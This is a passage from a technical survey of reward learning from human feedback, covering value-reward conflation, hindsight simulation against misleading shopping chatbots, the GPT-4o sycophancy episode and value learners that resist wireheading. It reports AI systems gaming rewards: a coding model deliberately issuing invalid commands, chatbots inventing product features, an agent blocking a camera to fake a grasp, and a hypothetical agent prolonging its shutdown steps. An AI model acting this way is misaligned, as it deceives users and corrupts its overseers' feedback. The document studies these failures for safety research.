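1. **Slight conflation is enough.** For any fixed minimum degree of conflation β*, the proxy leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3. These bounds are cautious, since for β* = 0.03 they require M to exceed 10,000, while 100 is enough in the table.
2. **Comparisons can produce complete conflation.** Suppose raters compare single steps from the same state, judge each by the value of the state it leads to, and choose according to the logistic formula. Suppose also that the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited. A method that assumes raters count only reward will then learn the value function, up to a constant.
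3. **The reward learned in this way fails in the example.** Under the same conditions, the best policy for the learned reward has a true average of −1 whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed 1.01. The goal isn't worth the cost of the stepping stone unless M exceeds 1, so the method fails almost as soon as there is anything to gain.

Suppose a rater compares two steps from the stepping stone, one that stays and one that reaches the goal. The goal's value is only 1.97 higher, so the rater chooses it 88% of the time. A rater who counted only reward would choose the goal practically every time, because the gap in reward is 101. The method infers a small difference in reward from the 88%, so it assigns the stepping stone nearly as much reward as the goal.

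More comparisons wouldn't help if raters kept judging this way, because the second theorem already assumes unlimited data. Real raters might stop expecting the agent to reach the goal if it never moved on from the stepping stone. They would then stop valuing the stepping stone, but the theorems don't cover raters who change their expectations.

### Beyond the three states

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes misalignment to two properties of the environment. An agent can't visit high-reward states often, but it can frequently visit some high-value states whose reward is well below average.

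Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents on learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and the reward model gave high reward for climbing it. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because it could keep collecting reward there but could collect the reward for finishing the level only once.

The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A reward model trained on choices between their transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the AI could earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, if an agent's goal is to shut down and it is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it could earn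 more reward by repeating those steps and staying on.

These last two cases are hypothetical, and the paper states the limits of its results. The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to future work. The definition of conflation is also probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. With clips longer than one step, the method learns some blend of the two. The paper predicts severe misalignment in that case too, but the second and third theorems cover only single steps.

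### Giving the future its own term

If raters look ahead, the formula can include what they expect. Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward earned during the clip plus a value for the state in which it ends:

score = Σr + V(last state)

The method learns r and V together from the choices, then trains the agent on r alone. It can separate them because r counts at every step and V counts only at the end of a clip. Suppose one clip shows the agent in the common state for two steps and then on the stepping stone for one, while another shows it in the common state for one step and then on the stepping stone for two. Both clips end in the same state, so V cancels. The second clip has one more step with a reward of −1, so a rater prefers the first clip 73% of the time. From choices like this, the method can learn that the stepping stone has a negative reward.

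Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function r and a value function V together fit all of a person's choices between clips, then r correctly expresses that person's preferences. The proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's preferences over endless futures, and that the person judges each clip by the future they imagine following it. The result holds even if they imagine the wrong future, because their mistaken beliefs affect V rather than r.

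They tested the method with two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. The researchers had made the task harder by excluding pairs that ended in the same state. Learning was faster when they allowed only those pairs. It slowed considerably when they made the values larger, which is a problem for cases like the stepping stone, where a value of 97 can easily hide a reward of −1. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that people choose this way.

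### Judging the decision

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare how well the agent acted. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, and a clip's regret is the sum over its steps. In the chess example, the queen sacrifice has a value of 0.6 and the retreat has a value of 0.1, so their regrets are 0 and 0.5. The logistic formula predicts that a rater will prefer the sacrifice 62% of the time.

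Raters who judge by regret and raters who judge by bootstrapped return both look ahead, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose one clip shows the agent waiting on the stepping stone, and another shows it trying and failing to leave the common state. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return will almost always choose the first clip because it ends in a better state, while one who judges by regret will choose the second 88% of the time, because waiting has a regret of 1.97 and trying to leave has none.

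If the method wrongly assumes that raters count only reward, this difference determines whether it produces the best or the worst policy in the stepping stone example. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when raters choose by regret, the method learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. The best action in every state then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best policies stay the same. On the stepping stone, waiting would earn −1.97 per step and moving on would earn 0, so the method would produce the best policy from these raters.

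The reward model's inputs also matter. An advantage is a property of an action, and a reward that depends only on the state can't penalise waiting on the stepping stone without also penalising an agent that passes through. In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model received only the last four observations, not the action.

The learned advantages are only estimates, and small errors can add up. If the best actions score 0.1 instead of 0, an agent can gain reward without limit by going in circles, so it never finishes. If they score slightly below 0, it maximises reward by finishing as soon as possible, even when it shouldn't. Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the learned reward over time with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this explanation correctly predicted which agent would do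 better in 73 of them. However, the researchers developed the explanation by studying 90 small grid worlds and seem to have tested it on the same ones.

Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, and chatbot training already comes close to this. Developers trained ChatGPT and similar models on comparisons between replies, and treated each reply as a separate task. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a conversation has many turns, but it makes sense if the scores are advantages. Treating replies separately also avoids rewarding the model for prolonging a conversation. Adding up the same scores over a whole conversation would remove that protection.

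The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best action. Marklund and Van Roy describe a rater who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left will bring it there. An agent that knows the real map, and assumes the rater does too, will infer that there is a large reward on the left. This table gives their analysis of whether each method learns a reward that matches the rater's preferences, given unlimited data:

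| How the rater chooses | Method assumes reward only | Method assumes regret | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, though it fails when raters judge decisions using mistaken beliefs about the world. The delivery game doesn't show which model describes people best, because its main comparison was between regret and reward alone. Regret in that game includes the values of both the clip's starting state and its ending state, while bootstrapped return leaves out the starting value.

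Another option is to change how raters judge clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes this approach, and notes that judging clips only by their reward remains appealing because it makes learning simpler. The 2017 instructions were an early attempt to influence raters, but the Enduro raters still rewarded progress. Training people to judge by regret may be more natural, but they would still need to know what the best action was.

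### Asking why something is valuable

A more ambitious proposal is to learn how a person's values depend on one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. An inverse reinforcement learning agent might conclude that she finds the vaccination itself rewarding. An agent that understood her reason could predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding the flu.

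De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, according to the person's beliefs, to other outcomes they care about. If Miriam rates having the flu at −100, believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and sees no intrinsic value in being vaccinated, then being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her.

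The same reasoning can separate reward from value in the three-state example. Subtracting the goal's value from the stepping stone's gives 97.06 − 99.03 = −1.97, and adding back the average reward of 0.97 gives the true reward of −1. This works only if the learned function is pure value, rather than an unknown mixture of reward and value, and the agent knows what the rater expected to happen next.

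De Font-Reaulx offers a formula but no experiments, and the approach would need a detailed model of each person's beliefs. Even a perfect model would leave a difficult choice when those beliefs are false. If someone smokes only because they wrongly think it will hardly affect their health, an assistant could either help them get cigarettes or act on what they would want if they knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

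## Advice that is rated before its consequences are known

A rater who judges advice by its expected consequences can predict them wrongly, and the agent being rated may cause the error. For example, a customer who wants an 8K television might ask a shop's chatbot which of three models has that resolution. None does, but the chatbot names two. The customer gives the chat a top rating, buys one of the two and discovers the mistake at home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training a chatbot on such ratings teaches it to give answers like this. As a remedy, they tested showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

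The method failed in the stepping stone example even though raters could forecast perfectly, because it treated value as reward. In the shop example, the forecast itself is wrong.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Raters give foresight feedback before they have seen the consequences of an action, and hindsight feedback afterwards. An overseer who approves an action for its expected results also gives foresight feedback. Liang and colleagues define a value for each kind of feedback. Here, s is the real situation, such as which televisions have 8K, and z is the user's state of mind after the chat, which determines what they buy. EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility if the situation is s and they act on z.

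- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) when s comes from the user's own beliefs.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) when s comes from a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes.

Suppose the customer in the shop gets a utility of 1 from buying a suitable television at the lowest available price, −1 from buying an unsuitable one, and 0 from leaving without buying. If the customer believes with probability p that the cheapest television has 8K, the expected utility of buying it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the chatbot's false claim raises p to 0.9, the foresight value is 0.8. If the chatbot honestly says that none of the televisions has 8K, the customer leaves and the foresight value is 0. Under the logistic formula for comparisons, a rater would prefer the false answer 69% of the time. A world model that includes the specifications gives the bad purchase a hindsight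 value of −1, so the rater would prefer the honest answer 73% of the time.

Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds another 0.2 to the foresight value, whether or not the television has 8K. Training on foresight feedback therefore rewards any statement that makes the customer more hopeful. As a result, the chatbot exaggerates or invents good features and plays down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call positive illusion.

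### Three kinds of advice

The researchers built three settings, in which a chatbot advises people on online marketplace products, restaurants or online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. In each chat, the user chooses one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, each present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can read the full table of options, but the user has to ask it for this information.

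Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbots, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users. The larger model chatted with the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 cases for testing.

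They measured utility from the table of features, so a chatbot couldn't raise it with words:

- A user who buys nothing gets 0.
- A user who buys something that fails their requirement gets −1.
- A user who buys something suitable gets the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

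Under ordinary training, the simulated user chose between the shops straight after the chats. Under hindsight simulation, the user first decided what to buy, and the 70-billion-parameter model then simulated what they would find out. The user learned everything under oracle hindsight, but only a little under partial hindsight, such as whether the product they had bought met their requirement. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Unlike PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

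| Training method | When users judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that failed their requirement. Yet the users were almost perfectly satisfied with the advice, and their satisfaction had risen throughout training while utility fell. The restaurant and course settings showed the same gap between satisfaction and utility, and hindsight simulation raised utility there too.

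A utility of 0.18 is a modest success, since a chatbot whose customers never bought anything would score 0. Partial hindsight mostly stopped the chatbot from doing harm. The best possible average is below 1, because in some cases no option meets the requirement and the right advice is to leave.

### People in place of simulated users

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement for the product, then questioned a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. They decided whether to buy, then rated the chat from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chat again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product.

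| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, so a company comparing them on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to reject the worse one. The worse chatbot's first ratings also had no significant correlation with utility, and its users could not tell good advice from bad when they gave those ratings.

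The study simplified shopping a good deal. Participants made imaginary purchases, chose from three fixed moves, and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. A television's resolution is also unusually easy to check. In a separate test of the simulated users, the 70-billion-parameter model preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%.

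The effects also appeared outside shopping when the researchers gave the marketplace chatbots standard tests of honesty and privacy, without further training. HaluEval tests whether a chatbot can tell if a text contains invented claims, and TrustLLM measures several kinds of trustworthiness.

| Test of Llama-3-8B | Before training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
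| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, avoiding false claims | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight simulation did best in every row, and it also beat immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Most of the differences are small, though, and the sycophancy scores barely changed. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 0.50 is about what guessing would get, and 0.58 is not much better.

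### When the simulator is wrong

Nobody can simulate the future accurately, but Liang and colleagues argue that simulation errors give the chatbot no new reason to mislead, because the errors don't depend on what it told the user. The method would be of little use if they did. This requires keeping the chat out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise the false claim about 8K could affect the simulated outcome, and the rater would again be relying on what the chatbot said.

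The argument holds for random errors. If the simulator reports the wrong result for one purchase in five, regardless of the product, a suitable television at the lowest price averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and an unsuitable one averages −0.6. Leaving still scores 0. The order is unchanged, so honest advice still scores highest, although the smaller gaps between scores make it slower to learn.

The claim that simulator errors give no incentive to deceive is too strong, because systematic errors can create one. Suppose the simulator treats every expensive television as having 8K, when none does. If a chatbot admits this, the customer leaves and the score is 0. If it claims that the expensive one has 8K, the customer buys it and the simulator scores this as a success. The chat didn't affect the simulator's error, but it determined whether the customer made the purchase that the simulator overrates.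 The definitions allow this because the hindsight value also depends on the user's state of mind z.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result about agents that report on something their evaluator may be unable to observe, such as whether a piece of code is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn how they arise, then every agent that is "robustly capable" in the paper's sense will report what the evaluator would believe instead of what is true. An agent may also do this when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation.

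Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B predict outcomes for its own training. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is far better than −0.71, and the drop is hardly larger than the reported uncertainty. Ordinary inaccuracy in the simulator therefore seems to do little harm. But the experiment didn't separate random errors from predictable ones, and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot may not be capable enough to exploit the predictable ones.

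Even an accurate simulator can allow deception if it reveals too little. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight named only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the simulated outcome was satisfactory, although the utility was only 770/950, or 0.81. With partial hindsight, buyers don't learn about the products they didn't buy, so their feedback can't penalise a chatbot for hiding them.

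The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps distorts the difference in utility between two courses of action by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error after fifty steps is at most 0.05, out of a possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, it can be up to 60 out of 100. For advice about a career or an illness, most of the important consequences could come after the simulation ends. The researchers accept that long chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate method.

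### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

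According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably made the sycophancy worse. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which seems to have added to the problem in some cases.

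The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users, compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In the shopping study, users rated the misleading chatbot 3.74 and the better one 3.69, so it isn't surprising that a comparison based on immediate reactions missed the problem.

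This is weaker evidence about cause than the shopping experiment, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison in which only the thumbs ratings changed. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but a later rating helps only if the user has found out by then that the advice was bad. Someone who ends a friendship because a chatbot agreed that the friend was toxic may remain satisfied for years.

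Ratings of Anthropic's Claude support that worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or personal decision to the model. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Among conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, the share was well below average when users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, but still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most users in the latter group expressed no regret.

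The low ratings partly result from the method, since the classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because these users had already acted, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, and still hadn't recognised the problem. Such ratings don't necessarily affect a model's behaviour directly. When Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

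### Waiting for real outcomes

A company could wait to observe what happens to users instead of simulating it, as Meta does to test its models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team compared each new version with the old one over seven days of real use. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

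The same team tried to predict users' immediate reactions and found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long replies over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor favoured flattery too. Both are failures of credit assignment, because the rating arrives late and is attached to whatever came last. In the twelfth version, the new replies' win rate according to the reward model rose to 70.7%, while real engagement fell. Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only to help select training examples.

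A week of use is a later signal than a thumbs-up, but it measures whether people keep talking to the chatbot, not whether they are better off, so a sycophantic character might score well on it.

In programming, the outcomes that can be measured are closer to what the user wants. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, train the coding model in the Cursor editor on how users respond to its suggested edits, usually within an hour. They prefer real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. They can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

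The model exploited the reward even though it was based on real outcomes. The team had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed both and changed the reward. They argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people who are trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for a missing edit but less so for a hidden bug, which can stay in the code for months while the edit counts as a success.

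*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows with simulated customers that users can't report failures they can't see. Small language models handled requests about flights and shop orders, and each night they trained on conversations that a separate model had judged successful from the customer's reaction. The customers could not see the company's database. One asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had failed to do so. The judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures that the customers had mistaken for successes.

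After 30 days, training on reactions had lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes lowered it to 13%, apparently because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model lost skill at the others. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference on airline tasks is much clearer, at 2% for training on reactions and 35% for training on true outcomes.

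Kongsilp suggests using what customers do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, since politeness doesn't affect these actions and they can expose failures that nobody noticed at first. The proposal is untested, and waiting for these actions would conflict with what Jackson and colleagues recommend. They want each version of a model to learn from its own behaviour, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimisation. With a new version every five hours, a product returned after thirty days would provide feedback on a model 144 versions out of date.

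## An agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

An agent built to maximize reward will still do so when the reward signal arrives later or is more accurate. If a shop's chatbot earns reward whenever a customer keeps a product, it can score well by giving good advice or by making returns difficult. Another approach is to change the agent's goal to doing what people want, and have it treat each reward as evidence of what that is. The chatbot then gains nothing by making returns difficult, just as a doctor gains nothing by cooling the thermometer used to check a patient for fever.

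### From maximising reward to learning values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents of this kind and called them value learners. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning, in the real world, can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People don't have that goal, so a very capable agent that did would often work against them. A value learner instead assigns a probability to each of many possible utility functions and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. The designer doesn't have to know the right function in advance, but must specify what counts as evidence about it.

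To prevent self-delusion, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent apply a single known utility function to its model of the world instead of to a sensor reading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that would assign 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones. The program would have no reason to alter its sensors, because that wouldn't win the game.

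The drawback is that someone has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation, which designers may be unable to read. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, one version of a model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed utility function would then favour the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed.

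People may already learn their own values from reward. The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. On hearing that escamoles are ant larvae, the person feels disgusted and lowers that estimate. Later, the person attributes the disgust to a general aversion to insects and partly disregards it. The post relies on introspection, but a value learner would also need to discount signals that have another explanation, such as a perfect score caused by a tampered sensor.

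### Judging by future beliefs

A value learner scores an action roughly as follows:

value of a = Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u P(u | w) u(w)

Here w is a complete course of events, e is the evidence so far, and P(u | w) is the probability the agent would give to utility function u after living through w. An easy mistake is to use the agent's current probabilities instead. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what happens then with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent gives even odds to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which utility function is right.

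If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. These outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 at the agent's current even odds, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. It does ask if it values each outcome by what it will believe after hearing the answer, because the outcomes are then worth 1 and 3, an average of 2. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that has to deliver a sandwich.

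Using future beliefs creates another problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, since it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because in this example only an actual answer changes the agent's probabilities. So the agent avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. If cakes were the easier option, it would make an effort to ask.

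This weakens the LessWrong post's argument that value learners can't wirehead in the usual way. According to the post, such an agent revises its utility function by abstract inference from its history, so physical tampering can't rewrite it. But the agent can still choose which evidence it receives, even if it can't change its rule for interpreting that evidence.

### True reward, observed reward and delusion

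Everitt and Hutter examined this problem for a value learner whose evidence is the reward itself. A judge with the true utility function u* looks at the state s and gives it a true reward, ř = u*(s). The agent receives only an observed reward, r = d(ř), where the delusion function d describes how the sensors in that state convert the true reward into the observed one. An accurate sensor leaves the true reward unchanged, and a sensor stuck at 1 turns every true reward into 1.

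*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) mentions a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to hold the object. If holding the object is worth 1, the true reward was 0 but the observed reward was 1. The paper treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, in which the agent interferes with the measurement. In other kinds, the agent exploits a measurement that works as designed but captures the goal badly.

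The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will then show r.
- C concerns what is valuable. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the functions that give state s a utility of r.

When the agent observes r in state s, it updates C by Bayes' rule:

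C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The term C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore discards every utility function for which u(s) differs from the observed reward r, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The formula assumes the sensor is never faulty, so the agent can't dismiss a reading as an error.

It then values an action by the utility it expects to assign afterwards:

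V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵣ B(r | s) Σᵤ C(u | s, r) u(s)

This agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward. After a reading of r in state s, every remaining function gives s a utility of r, so the last sum is r and V(a) is the expected reward. Learning a utility function from reward therefore gives no protection by itself.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the program can lose the game or keep it undecided, and it can set its sensor to any reading. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, u₁, and 1/3 to an alternative, u₂. Both value an undecided game at 0, but u₁ values a loss at −1 and u₂ values it at 1. If the program loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the reading rules out u₁, and the program becomes certain that u₂ is correct and that losing was worth 1. It therefore prefers losing and deceiving itself to keeping the game undecided.

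### A constraint on the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs agree about the reward in every state the action could lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0

If the program fixes its sensor at 1 and loses, B assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3. The constraint therefore forbids the action, and nobody has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor in advance.

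The proof that the constraint removes the incentive to wirehead takes two steps. For an allowed action, the average of the agent's future probabilities for u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) × C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) Σᵣ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The constraint permits the replacement of B by C, after which C(r | s) cancels. The remaining sum is 1, because each function assigns exactly one reward to each state. Putting this average into the value formula gives

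V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the undecided game is worth 0.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the game undecided, accurate sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, accurate sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | forbidden |

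The agent can still learn, because the constraint applies only to the average over possible readings. If it loses with an accurate sensor and observes −1, it becomes certain of u₁. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Self-delusion is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

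They also ran a small experiment with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3. The agents could move to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the value learner to choose only states with an accurate sensor. The experiment confirms that the method works when the agent predicts every sensor correctly, but it doesn't test inaccurate predictions.

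### Limits of the constraint

The constraint can allow a sensor that reverses every reward. Everitt and Hutter include such a sensor among the allowed ones in their chess example, apparently by mistake. After a loss, the reversed sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, whereas C assigns that reading a probability of 1/3, so the constraint rules the sensor out. But if the program considered the two utility functions equally likely, both probabilities would be 1/2 and the constraint would allow it. The program would then learn from a loss that losing is good.

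The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to reverse the sensor. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately alters them. They consider this realistic because tampering usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. The assumption excludes signals that are wrong for any other reason, such as when scoring software records a loss as a win.

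The designer also needs a prior C that agrees with B wherever the sensor is accurate. One way is to find a few states where the sensor is known to be accurate, then solve for the probabilities to assign to the utility functions so that C gives the predicted readings in those states. In the experiment, with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. It is unclear how to do this for an unlimited class of utility functions, or how much harm follows if no prior fits exactly.

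The alternative is to start from C and specify how the sensor would distort the reward in each state. This would let the agent explain readings away, as the person does with the escamoles. But a designer who could do this could build an agent that maximises the true reward directly, without the constraint. Everitt and Hutter fear that specifying the distortion will be too hard in most cases.

The theorem covers one action followed by one reward, so it does not address delay. In a game of forty moves with a single result, if every move leaves even a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor will fail before the end, every move can lead to a state where B and C disagree. The constraint as written could then forbid every move. Everitt and Hutter ask whether B and C could agree only on average over states, but they leave open both this question and the extension to sequences of actions.

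A simpler agent for longer tasks would maximise expected utility under its current probabilities and update them after each reward. Its goal would then change at every step, so it would have a reason to stop itself from learning. To avoid this, Everitt and Hutter use the agent's future probabilities in the value formula.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that take many actions while they are still learning what to pursue. Each candidate reward function scores a complete history, so the score can come as late as one likes. A learning process assigns probabilities to these functions after each complete history. Two properties describe how much control the agent has over it:

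- A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in.
- A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with.

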